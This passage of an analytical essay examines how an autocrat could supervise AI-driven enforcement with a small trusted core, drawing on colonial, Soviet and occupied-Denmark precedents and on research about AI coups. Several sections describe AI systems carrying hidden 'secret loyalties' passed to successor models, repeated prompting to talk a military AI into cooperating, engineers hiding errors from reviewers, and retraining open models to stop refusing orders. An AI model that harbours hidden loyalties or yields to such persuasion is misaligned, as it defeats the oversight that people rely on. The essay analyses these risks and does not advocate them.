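On a normal day, 2,800 wrong decisions take effect. Delay results in the fewest mistakes, but after ten days of unrest 315,000 cases would be waiting. Once referrals returned to normal, the core could review 4,500 old cases a day and would need ten weeks to catch up. By then, many of the people the ruler wanted to arrest would have gone into hiding, and many of those arrested by mistake would have spent those weeks in prison.

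Staffing for the worst days would take 900 reviewers at work, or about 1,400 on the payroll, and most would have little to do in a normal month. The ruler would have to trust all of them before the unrest began. A precaution that requires fewer people is to postpone permits and fines, which can wait, and give most of the core's time to the gravest cases. If 2,000 of the 54,000 daily referrals concerned shootings or the arrest of officers, the 375 reviewers could spend half an hour on each of those but would have less than a minute and a half for every other file.

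## Past regimes in which a few trusted people supervised many others

Rulers have governed large populations with fewer people than the 1,400 reviewers a core might need on its worst days. About a thousand officials ran British India, and Germany may have supervised occupied Denmark with 89. These figures exclude the people who did most of the work, and both arrangements needed their cooperation to last.

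### The Indian Civil Service

The Indian Civil Service was the senior branch of Britain's administration in India from 1858 to 1947. Its thousand or so members, at first almost all British, were responsible for more than 300 million people, or about 300,000 each. India had 250 districts with an average of 1.2 million inhabitants. A member of the service usually headed each one, collecting the land tax, trying criminal cases and directing the police.

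The district head settled tax disputes, tried the more serious cases and decided when to ask for soldiers. He left almost everything else to Indian clerks, village headmen and the accountants who kept the land records. In the terms used earlier, he mostly issued standing orders and heard appeals, and he seldom approved an action in advance. In large parts of the country, Indian princes governed their own states under British supervision.

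He looked for mistakes by touring the villages in the cool months and receiving petitions. Otherwise he depended on reports from the people he was supposed to be checking. The economist Josiah Stamp retold the story of an old judge who warned a young official fond of statistics that every figure originally came from a village watchman, who put down whatever he pleased. Officials at headquarters could not correct such figures, however carefully they read them.

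India's police force had about 310,000 men in 1920. It had only 743 senior posts in 1924, about one for every 400 policemen, and Indians held 77 of them. The army backed up the police. After the rebellion of 1857, the British kept roughly one British soldier for every two or three Indian ones, and kept most of the artillery in British hands. So the thousand officials relied on several hundred thousand armed men, most of whom were Indian and could refuse orders.

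The rebellion of 1857 began among Indian soldiers and led the British government to take over India from the East India Company. In February 1946, sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in Bombay and other ports, and the British left the following year. The mutiny was only one of the reasons, and probably not the main one, since Britain was exhausted by the war and faced a mass independence movement. The supervising core had also changed by then. Fewer than half of the Indian Civil Service's members were European, because the British had gradually had to admit Indians.

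Still, the service lasted almost 90 years, so a tiny core isn't necessarily unstable.

### The thin white line in Africa

British India was an extreme case even among colonies. In the late 1930s, barely 3,000 Europeans administered almost 90 million people in Britain's, France's and Belgium's African colonies (Richens 2009, *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'*). The British colonies averaged one administrator for about 37,000 Africans, with one for 19,000 in Kenya and one for 56,000 in Nigeria. French-ruled Niger had one for 203,000.

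These ratios depend heavily on whom one counts. For decades, historians repeated a figure of 35,000 Africans per administrator in the Belgian Congo. Richens points out that this figure omits 412 European agents who worked in the districts, and including them lowers it to about 15,000. Kirk-Greene counted 331 administrators in Nigeria in 1920, whereas Richens found 265 on the official list. The totals also exclude European police and soldiers, technical departments and all African staff.

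With so few people, the colonial powers had to govern through chiefs and customary law, which limited what they could achieve. British officials tried and failed to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land. Once officials had accepted custom as a source of authority, Africans could dispute what the custom was. One official in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, complained that making up new traditions had become a rural industry. In the 1930s, chiefs there also organized boycotts in which farmers refused to sell their cocoa.

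*Masters of all they surveyed?*, a Times Higher Education review of Kirk-Greene's study of colonial administrators, concludes that government in most of Britain's overseas empire could do little beyond maintaining law and order. A modern ruler who wanted to read everyone's messages and regulate what parents teach their children would be attempting far more than any district officer did.

### Commissars and tsarist officers

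In the Russian Civil War, the Bolsheviks needed an army, but few of them knew how to command one. So they recruited or conscripted officers from the old imperial army, whose officer corps had numbered about 250,000. By August 1920 about 48,000 of these officers were serving in the Red Army, many with little reason to want the Bolsheviks to win. The party posted a trusted political commissar beside each important commander.

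Leon Trotsky, who ran the army, set out the duties of officers and commissars in an order of April 1918. The officer alone was responsible for the military merits of a plan. His orders needed a commissar's signature, but by signing, the commissar vouched only that the order had no treasonable purpose. A commissar who thought a plan was militarily unsound had to let it through and report his objection to his superiors. He could block it only if he had good grounds to believe that the motive was counter-revolutionary.

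Commissars thus checked officers' obedience and left military competence to the experts. This suited supervisors who knew less than the people they supervised. A former metalworker couldn't judge an artillery plan, but he might notice that a colonel was meeting the wrong people. However, an officer who wanted to lose a battle could do it with a plan that looked like an honest mistake. A loyal core supervising an AI more expert than itself would have the same difficulty, and it couldn't look for signs of disloyalty in the AI's social contacts.

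The commissars also relied on party members in the ranks, who reported on officers, and on the secret police, which had its own branch in the army. In September 1918 Trotsky ordered the arrest of the families of officers who defected, although the army seems to have enforced this unevenly. These threats worked because officers had families and wanted to live, and nobody has equivalent leverage over an AI.

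Serious betrayals still happened. In July 1918 Mikhail Muravyov, a former tsarist officer who commanded the whole eastern front, turned against the government and tried to take his troops with him. Local Bolsheviks killed him within days. In June 1919 the commander of the Ninth Army, Nikolai Vsevolodov, defected. The arrangement also divided the party, and at its March 1919 congress a faction drawn largely from Bolsheviks serving in the army opposed the return to conventional military organization.

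The Bolsheviks won the war with these officers, so the supervision worked well enough. But a commissar usually watched only one commander and that commander's staff, so the army needed thousands of commissars, and every important order needed two signatures. In the 1920s, as the Red Army acquired commanders it trusted, it began to return to single command. It brought the commissars back during Stalin's purge in 1937 and again after the German invasion in 1941, both times because it mistrusted its officers. It dropped dual command in October 1942, partly because decisions had to be made quickly.

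### Denmark under German supervision

Germany occupied Denmark on April 9, 1940, and promised to leave its internal affairs to the Danes. The king, government, courts and police stayed, and the Germans made their wishes known through their embassy. Werner Best, an SS lawyer, became Germany's chief representative in Denmark in 1942. According to a Goodreads review of Mark Mazower's *Hitler's Empire*, Best thought Germany could run Denmark through its own Foreign Ministry, and France, Belgium and the Netherlands through those countries' civil services.

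The figure of 89 German supervisors in Denmark comes from a weak source, *"Soft" totalitarianism in the Third Reich* (Charlton, 2025), a blog post arguing that Western countries are totalitarian today. Charlton credits the figure to Rowland White's book *Mosquito* and adds that Norway required 3,000. Denmark had about 3.8 million inhabitants and Norway 2.9 million, so these figures would mean one German supervisor for about 43,000 Danes and one for fewer than 1,000 Norwegians.

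Even if both numbers are only roughly right, the gap is large for two countries that the same regime invaded on the same day. Norway had fought for two months, and its king and government had escaped to London. Denmark's government had stayed and agreed to cooperate. The number of supervisors Germany needed seems to have depended much more on how each country had responded to the invasion than on how many people one German could supervise.

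The Germans made the decisions that mattered to them. At their insistence, Denmark outlawed its Communist Party and joined Germany's pact against international communism. It also supplied Germany with food, ships, weapons and cement. *På Førerens ordre*, Lauridsen and Lundtofte's collection of portraits of 64 Germans sent to Denmark, describes how German war orders went through the existing Danish system of contracts and controls. Germany therefore did not have to build an administration to collect the goods.

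Daily life in the port of Esbjerg better illustrates how the supervision worked. Jensen describes in *Wie die Made im Speck?* how a German consul visited the police chief, Børge Hebo, on the first morning of the occupation and asked him to help seize the British and French consuls' archives. Hebo telephoned the ministry of justice and then refused, citing Germany's own promises, and the consul accepted his refusal. For the next three years, Danish police in principle dealt alone with Danes who harmed German interests. German commanders complained repeatedly about the townspeople's behaviour and grew increasingly frustrated with Hebo's stalling.

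Hebo had his own reasons to do most of what the Germans wanted, because the Danes kept control of their courts only as long as their police kept the peace and caught spies and saboteurs. He could refuse the rest because the German commanders were unsure what they were allowed to do.

The 89 people said to have supervised the whole country had a large military force behind them. Jensen cites an estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 German soldiers in Esbjerg, a town of about 32,500 people, for most of the occupation. That garrison alone was at least 30 times as large as the supervising group.

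The arrangement broke down in August 1943, after the war had turned against Germany. A strike in Esbjerg set off general strikes in other towns, the government rejected further German demands, and on August 29 the Germans declared martial law. The Gestapo, the German secret police, began to operate in Denmark the next month. When the Danish authorities refused in 1944 to have their police guard businesses against sabotage, the Germans deported a large part of the police force to concentration camps. They then had to set up a new force of Danish collaborators.

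The core was also unreliable. On September 8, 1943, Best proposed to Hitler that Germany deport Denmark's Jews. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM), he then had second thoughts about the political consequences and told Georg Duckwitz, a German naval attaché, about the plan. Duckwitz and other German officials warned Danes outside the Jewish community, who passed the warning on, and most of the country's Jews escaped to Sweden. A few well-placed people ruined the operation without openly refusing an order.

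German officials also fought one another. Lauridsen and Lundtofte describe a regime of rival centres of power, in which the threat to Denmark's special treatment in the last years came from the German army and police. Officials who wanted to keep supervision light had to defend it against the army and police until the end.

Holbraad (2017) argues in *Danish Reactions to German Occupation* that each occupied country had its own history and position, and that Denmark was a special case to be examined separately. This is a reason to be cautious about applying Denmark's ratio of supervisors to supervised elsewhere. The way the arrangement failed is less peculiar to Denmark, since the British also lost India partly because people they depended on stopped cooperating.

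### What each layer loses

A ruler with a large human staff loses some control even if nobody is disloyal. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967), the economist Oliver Williamson modelled this as control loss. He defined control, *a*, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If each layer passes on the same fraction of what it received, then after *n* layers of subordinates

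*control at the bottom = aⁿ*

If each of the five layers below the ruler passes on 90 percent of what it receives (*a* = 0.9), about 59 percent survives (0.9⁵). If each layer passed on 95 percent, 77 percent would survive.

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, explain where the loss comes from. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass on a story or drawing one after another. In one chain of 18 people, each copied the previous person's sketch, and an owl turned into a recognizable cat. Orders change in a similar way on the way down, as do reports on the way up. Williamson also cited the economist Kenneth Boulding's suspicion that the heads of large authoritarian organizations tend to end up "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

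The number of layers depends on the span of control. If each manager can handle ten subordinates, a ruler needs five layers to reach 100,000 field staff. A wider span requires fewer layers but leaves managers less time for each subordinate, which may lower *a*.

Removing human layers should therefore reduce the loss. If the ruler instructs the core, the core instructs the AI, and each step preserves 90 percent of the ruler's intentions, 81 percent would survive. Even an AI much less reliable than a typical official could match the human hierarchy's 59 percent. If the core passes on 90 percent, the AI has to carry out only about 66 percent of what it receives. All copies of the AI can also receive the same text, whereas 100,000 officials would each hear a slightly different version.

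There are three reasons to expect a smaller gain. First, a large core has layers of its own. If each person can supervise ten others, a ruler with 420 reviewers needs three layers. If each layer preserves 90 percent of what the ruler wanted, the reviewers would be judging the AI's work against only 73 percent of it, and they might overturn decisions that the AI had got right. A core of ten people wouldn't have this problem, but it couldn't read 18,000 referrals a day.

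Shortening the chain of command also doesn't necessarily shorten the chain of reports. Nobody in the core can read a million case files, so one AI has to summarize them, and another may have to summarize the summaries. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated organizations in which the quality of communication changes over time. They conclude that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that its leaders can no longer find out what is wrong, so they can't fix it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a simulation, but a core that knows its AI only through AI summaries could plausibly end up in this position.

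Williamson's model treats every departure from an order as a loss. The economists Calvo and Wellisz questioned a different part of it, arguing that control loss doesn't limit an organization's size if employees can't tell when they're being watched. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say this has been mathematically refuted. Neither pair considers that a subordinate might improve an order by ignoring part of it. Hebo's stalling counts as lost control on Williamson's definition, yet for three years it probably helped keep Esbjerg quieter than strict obedience would have. Removing the human layers prevents such improvements as well as the distortions.

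### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Case | Supervisors | People per supervisor | Who did most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Civil Service | About 1,000 | 300,000 | Indian officials, police and princes |
| British, French and Belgian Africa, late 1930s | About 3,000 | 28,000 | Chiefs and African staff |
| Denmark, 1940–43 | 89 (weak source) | 43,000 | The Danish government and police |
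| Norway | 3,000 (weak source) | 980 | Norwegian officials |
| Red Army | Thousands of commissars | Usually one commander and his staff | Former tsarist officers and the troops |

The much larger ratios in the table aren't comparable to Waymo's 43 cars per remote assistant, because an assistant answers requests from the cars, while most Indians could go for years without the district head deciding anything about them. The last row is probably the closest to a core that reviews an AI's important decisions one by one, and the supervisors' span there was very small.

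The smaller cores could leave so much alone because their subordinates supplied judgment and local knowledge. A village headman knew which family would riot if the police arrested its eldest son. An AI that reads everyone's messages may know far more than he did about who met whom, but the headman's kind of knowledge is often not recorded. He also had to keep living among his neighbours if he got something wrong.

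This stake in the outcome may be the hardest thing to replace. Chiefs wanted to keep their position, Danish officials wanted to keep the Gestapo out, and policemen wanted their pay and a quiet district, so they dealt with trouble that no order had mentioned. An AI might do the same, and more consistently, if its developers trained it to. But somebody would have to plan and test for this, whereas the British got it from people who were looking after themselves.

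The same self-interest made subordinates dangerous. Soldiers, sailors, chiefs and strikers all acted together against a much smaller core. The ruler hopes that AI will end this danger, which is reasonable if the AI is obedient, since its copies have no villages to return to and no pay to strike over. But if the AI isn't obedient, or its developer has built in a limit the ruler doesn't know about, all the copies might refuse at once, whereas the mutiny of 1857 took weeks to spread from garrison to garrison and many regiments never joined.

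These cores could also fall back on some force that didn't depend entirely on the people they supervised. The British had British regiments, the commissars had the secret police, and Best had the German army. When the Danish police stopped cooperating, German soldiers and policemen could take over some of their work, though badly and brutally. If a ruler's clerks, police and drones all ran on one AI and it failed, the ruler would have only whatever human force had been kept in reserve.

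## Who can give orders, and what power the core's members gain

An AI that can freeze bank accounts or send police to someone's flat needs a rule about whose orders it accepts. If one password is enough, anyone who steals it can command the police. If only the ruler can give orders, enforcement may stall while the ruler is in surgery, and it is unclear who takes command if the ruler dies. A ruler therefore has good reason to share this authority with members of the core, who may then use it for their own purposes.

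### Two signatures

The US military protects its nuclear weapons with two-person control. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step. In the underground centres that launch Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a crew in another centre must turn its keys too.

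Two-person control doesn't cover the decision to attack, which the president can make alone. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him. It wanted officers to stop each other from launching without an order, but not to question the order itself.

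The core does have to question what the AI proposes, and requiring two members to approve each order reduces errors. If each independently approves a wrong order 5 percent of the time, both approve it only 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But the same requirement lets either member block an order that the ruler wants. If each independently refuses a given order 10 percent of the time, whether from conscience, caution or ambition, it passes only 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

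| Signatures required | Wrong orders approved | Wanted orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 90% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 81% |
| All of three | 0.01% | 73% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 97% |

If any two of the three core members can approve an order, no single member can block one and few wrong orders get through. However, two members can also act without the third, who may be the ruler.

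The table assumes that members judge independently. If each approves a wrong order with probability *p*, and their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, then

*chance that both approve = p² + ρp(1 − p)*

If *p* is 5 percent and the correlation is 0.5, two people would both approve 2.6 percent of wrong orders, about ten times as many as the table shows. Their decisions could easily be that correlated if they read the same AI summary.

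A veto sometimes helps the ruler. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, thinking war might have begun. Vasily Arkhipov, a staff officer on board, is usually credited with talking him out of it. Historians dispute how close the captain came to firing and whether he formally needed Arkhipov's consent. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was looking for a way out of the crisis, so he is very unlikely to have regretted Arkhipov's refusal.

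A member who can block orders can also ask for something in return for approving them. Small abuses would be hard to see. In the million-decision example, a reviewer reads 60 files a day and overturns about 25 decisions, so selling one release a day would barely change the figures.

### Twenty members or three hundred

A small core looks safer to a ruler because it has fewer members who could defect or leak. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance per year of doing so, the chance that at least one of *n* members does in a given year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 18 percent with 20 members and 95 percent with 300, the number of reviewers at work in the earlier example.

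But each member of the smaller core holds more power. If members share authority equally, one defector takes 5 percent of it from a core of 20 and a third of a percent from a core of 300. Both cores lose an average of 1 percent of their authority per year. The ruler with 300 members loses a little almost every year, while the ruler with 20 loses nothing in most years and at least 5 percent in the others.

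One leak can reveal a whole plan, so a smaller core is better at keeping secrets. Even so, Werner Best's plan to deport Denmark's Jews leaked from a very small circle.

A ruler could also choose and watch 20 people more carefully. If that cut each member's yearly risk of defecting to 0.2 percent, the chance that at least one defects in a given year would fall from 18 to 4 percent. But a foreign intelligence service with a fixed budget could spend 15 times as much on tempting each of them.

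The least realistic assumption here is probably that members decide separately, since they know one another and all want to be on the winning side. Suppose that in 2 percent of years an event such as a ruler's stroke or an order to fire on a crowd makes every member reconsider, and each then has a 50 percent chance of defecting. Each member's average risk is still 1 percent a year. The chance that anyone defects in a given year falls to about 2 percent, whether the core has 20 members or 300, but when it happens, about half of them defect at once. If 20 members decided independently, the ruler would almost never lose ten in one year.

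Khrushchev faced this kind of collective defection twice. In June 1957 seven of the 11 full members of the Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, turned against him. He insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could remove him. Military aircraft brought its members to Moscow, and they kept him in office. In October 1964 the plotters, who included the head of the KGB, secured support in the Central Committee beforehand, and Khrushchev lost power within days. A ruler who had replaced most generals and officials with AI would have far fewer people to appeal to than Khrushchev had in 1957.

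### Loyal reviewers or good ones

Autocrats often settle for loyal people of modest ability. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models why. In the model, a competent adviser is better at judging which plots are likely to succeed, and so when to betray the dictator. Weak dictators, who have the most to fear from plots, give up the most competence. Promised rewards don't solve the problem, because the dictator may not deliver them, and the dictator can't punish the adviser if the plot succeeds.

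Alexei Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) emphasizes what happens to subordinates after a ruler loses power. Incompetent officials have more reason to defend the present ruler because they would probably lose everything under the next one, whereas capable officials can expect a decent position.

Both works are theoretical, and rulers in serious trouble sometimes choose ability over loyalty, as the Bolsheviks did when they hired the tsar's officers. But the trade-off is a particular problem for a core that reviews AI, because a mediocre reviewer can't rely on able deputies as a mediocre minister can. The reviewer's only help is the AI whose mistakes need catching. If choosing for loyalty lowers the catch rate from 0.8 to 0.5, and the AI still refers 90 percent of its errors, the review gain drops from 3.6 to 1.8. The AI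 then has to make about half as many mistakes to satisfy the same ruler.

Zakharov's argument also applies especially strongly to reviewers who understand AI, because companies and governments abroad would gladly hire them. A ruler could instead use loyalists only to watch for disobedience, as the Red Army's commissars did, and use other AIs to catch honest mistakes. That would suit the loyalists' abilities, but AI reviewers often miss the same mistakes as the AI they check.

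### The engineers behind the core

For the rest of the state's staff, AI might remove the trade-off. In their 2026 essay "The AI Autocrat", Gunitsky and the security researcher Bruce Schneier argue that it gives dictators two ways to do this. They can monitor subordinates more closely, which deters shirking, or replace them with machines that are both capable and obedient. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state network RT, has said that some of its presenters are AI-generated, and noted with satisfaction that they need no salary and won't get arrested. They also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022 when she ran onto the set of a Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign.

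Gunitsky and Schneier argue that this plan makes the ruler dependent on a different group of people. AI systems need a small staff of engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them, and the staff's work is too technical for a ruler to evaluate. The essay calls these people the "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Rome's emperors and by the second century was auctioning the empire.

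Engineers can decide which warnings reach the ruler and how they are presented, and they can adjust the software that selects which posts to suppress or whom to arrest. Gunitsky imagines a future version of June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow and Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. If software sorted the intercepted messages and camera feeds that carried such warnings, engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay the warnings by a few hours or make a recognition system fail. They could bring down the ruler without attacking him, as the Praetorian Guard did when it abandoned Nero for a rival.

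In hybrid enforcement, the engineers could have more influence than the core because they can change the rule for referring cases, which determines what every reviewer sees. A reviewer can reverse only one decision at a time. In the million-decision example, an engineer could hide 1,000 of the AI's mistakes a day by stopping their referral. The core would then receive 17,000 files instead of 18,000, and its members might welcome the lighter workload.

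The Kremlin seems to take this dependence seriously. It gave Russian IT specialists concessions such as subsidized mortgages and exempted them from the mobilization that Putin ordered seven months after the invasion. Gunitsky adds that a regime can't train replacements quickly. But the concessions are evidence only that the Kremlin feared losing engineers, who had leverage because they could leave. The idea that engineers could use their position to deceive a ruler remains hypothetical.

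A ruler could reduce the danger by requiring two engineers to approve each change to the software, or by having separate teams run separate warning systems. Both precautions require more engineers, and requiring two approvals would let either engineer delay an urgent repair.

Most autocracies also can't build the best AI themselves. Gunitsky notes that even in China private companies build the leading models, and that most other autocrats will have to rent AI from abroad, so some of their praetorians will be foreigners. Rulers have long used foreign guards to prevent coups, as the Byzantine emperors did with the Varangian Guard, because foreign soldiers have few local allies to plot with. A foreign AI company may also have few local allies, but it answers to another government.

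The US export-control order of June 2026 showed how suddenly access to an AI model can end. Schneier's *Essays* (2026) recounts that the order came three days after Anthropic released its Fable model, and that the company cut off all users because it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. A ministry that had handed its files to that model would have had no warning and no one in its own country to appeal to.

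### AI that watches officials

Officials can obstruct a ruler partly because the ruler can't see everything they do. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that this partial autonomy has helped civil servants resist abuses of power, and that AI is now removing it. States are collecting more data on their own officials, and AI can combine records that used to be kept in separate systems. Illiberal leaders can therefore find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa wants democracies to update the laws that protect civil servants.

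This kind of surveillance should work better than searching a whole population for dissidents, because governments have detailed records on their staff and quiet obstruction is much more common than organizing a revolt. In an invented example, a province has 50,000 officials, 5 percent of whom obstruct orders, and a system that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The system would flag 2,250 obstructive officials and 2,375 innocent ones, so almost half of its alarms would be correct, compared with only one in 1,000 in the earlier example of a population search.

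The same system would be much less useful for watching a carefully chosen core. If three of 300 members were disloyal, it would probably catch all or most of them, but it would also flag about 15 loyal members. A ruler who punished everyone it flagged would soon frighten the people the arrangement depends on. Someone also has to review the alarms, and a core member who does so can protect friends and denounce rivals.

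China's Zero Trust system searched for embezzlement and nepotism by cross-referencing more than 150 government databases, and Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. The bureaucrats who got it rolled back were numerous, and the state needed them. After automation, the remaining bureaucrats would have less power as a group, but a few might have access to the monitoring software, which could protect them better than complaining would.

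Whoever operates a system of control can also use it without the ruler's approval. In 2022, officials in Henan gave red health codes to bank depositors to keep them from a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as the clearest case of political manipulation of the health code system, and one that threatened the system's legitimacy. The disciplinary authorities in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, later punished five officials and announced that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. They found that two of the five had made the decision on their own authority and the others had carried it out.

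Requiring two signatures would not have prevented this, since two officials agreed on it. The case came to light because more than a thousand people could see the colour on their phones and tell each other about it. If the officials had secretly raised the same people's risk scores in a police database, the public and Beijing might never have learned of it.

### Replacing the engineers and the core

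One objection to Gunitsky and Schneier is that engineers and reviewers may hold their power only temporarily, because AI may eventually do the engineers' work and then the core's. Gunitsky describes meeting a prominent AI researcher in the summer of 2026 who was convinced that AI systems would soon run themselves, but Gunitsky doubts this will happen in the foreseeable future. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, expect that a successful coup leader could replace everyone, including their closest allies, with loyal AI and then act entirely at will.

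However, replacing the engineers doesn't necessarily free the ruler from them. Davidson and colleagues also describe secret loyalties, in which an AI appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. An AI that helps to build its successors could pass such a loyalty on to them. The last engineers to work on a ruler's system, or executives at the company that supplied it, could therefore try to make the AIs that replace the engineers loyal to themselves. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought that inserting a sophisticated secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed was still very difficult, but that more advanced AI would make it much easier. Detection may improve as well, and it is unclear whether it will improve faster than methods of inserting loyalties.

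Members of the core would also expect to be replaced eventually, and the ruler can't credibly promise to keep them on. That gives them a reason to act while their veto still matters. Even without plotting together, reviewers could protect their jobs by reporting more mistakes than the AI makes, because they supply much of the evidence on whether it still needs review. The ruler could check a sample of their reports, but would have to know enough to judge the cases or trust someone else who did.

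How much this matters in the long run depends on whether AI becomes reliable enough to need no supervision. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. That estimate rests largely on gut feeling, has wide ranges, and assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. A ruler with such an AI would hardly need a core. If the AI is less reliable than that, dismissing the core means letting the AI's remaining mistakes and disobedience take effect.

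### When the AI refuses

An AI could act as a check on the people who command it. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse orders that break important laws, including constitutional and criminal law. Otherwise, they warn, people could use the agents as "henchmen" that obey even illegal orders. They also argue that the law can impose duties on AI agents without granting them the rights of legal persons.

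In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) doubts that law can restrain autonomous AI at all, in democracies or in authoritarian states. He considers applying legal norms to AI a category mistake because AI has no legal personality and doesn't respond to sanctions. This is a good objection to threatening an AI with punishment, but it is less persuasive against O'Keefe's proposal, which relies on training the AI to follow the law before anyone gives it an order. Software can follow rules without responding to sanctions, as a bank's software does when it refuses an unauthorized transfer.

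A bigger weakness is that a ruler who controls the legislature can legalize the arrest of journalists, and a law-following AI might then arrest them. Even under a decent constitution, it may be unclear what the AI should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems will by default have less context than people and be easier to fool, for instance with false reports of recent events.

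They also worry that a commander could use AI and a lot of computing power to search for arguments that persuade a military system to cooperate. Asking soldiers to join a coup is dangerous because any of them may report it, whereas a ruler with a private copy of the AI can ask again and again. If each new justification had an independent 1 percent chance of working, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 would work. The same arithmetic makes a large core likely to contain a traitor, but here it helps the ruler. Monitoring that the ruler can't switch off would make such a search riskier, because someone else would see the failed attempts.

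For autonomous weapons, Davidson and colleagues recommend training the AI to obey the law and robustly refuse illegal orders, and having independent groups test it in a wide range of scenarios before deployment. More tentatively, they suggest forbidding such weapons to fire on a country's own citizens and leaving the human army to handle any domestic insurrection by people. Soldiers could then still refuse orders in the situation where a ruler would most want to avoid refusal.

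They also want to prevent any one person from controlling too many weapons. One way is to keep the existing chain of command, with junior officers each in charge of a small group of machines, so that a general can move a large force only through them. Another is to let large groups of machines act together but require several people to approve their orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and possibly a court could veto unlawful orders.

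Both designs create vetoes that an autocrat would want to avoid, and both depend on who chooses the people who hold them. If ten officers each command a tenth of the machines and each independently has an even chance of refusing an illegal order, all ten will comply only about once in 1,000 times. If the president has picked all ten for loyalty, they will probably all comply. Splitting command also gives limited protection if a tenth of the force is enough to seize power while the rest stays passive, so the other officers need the authority to intervene as well as the right to refuse.

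Davidson and colleagues also recommend a remote off-switch that doesn't rely on the AI's own judgement. It could stop a coup by machines with a secret loyalty. But whoever holds the switch can also disable the country's defences, so the same question arises of how many people should have to agree. A ruler who already has power might remove any of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues concede this for many of them, but argue that nobody could unilaterally remove others, such as legislative oversight or terms of service that a supplier enforces technically.

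### When the supplier refuses

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the most prominent test of a supplier's power to set such terms. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Courts have so far given conflicting answers. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported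 that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

That argument resembles Gunitsky and Schneier's warning to dictators, because a company that can change a model can also change what its customer's machines will do. A government may have an honest reason to dislike this even if it wants to act lawfully, and it has a stronger reason if it doesn't. The case also shows that refusing can hurt a supplier, which may discourage others from refusing. nonplus puts the combined probability of the routes to extreme power that involve only an AI company's leader at about 8 percent, mainly because the company's government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

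Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several companies whose systems come from different AI projects, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems can't compromise the whole force. But this also makes it easier for the government to replace a company that refuses an abusive contract. If three suppliers each independently had an even chance of refusing, all three would refuse only one time in eight. Common rules for all suppliers would reduce this problem, because the government couldn't avoid a restriction by switching companies.

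A ruler can also avoid suppliers' conditions by using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it. Neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on the ruler's own computers. Engineers can retrain it to stop refusing orders, but the ruler would need engineers with that skill and would have to trust them not to train in anything else.
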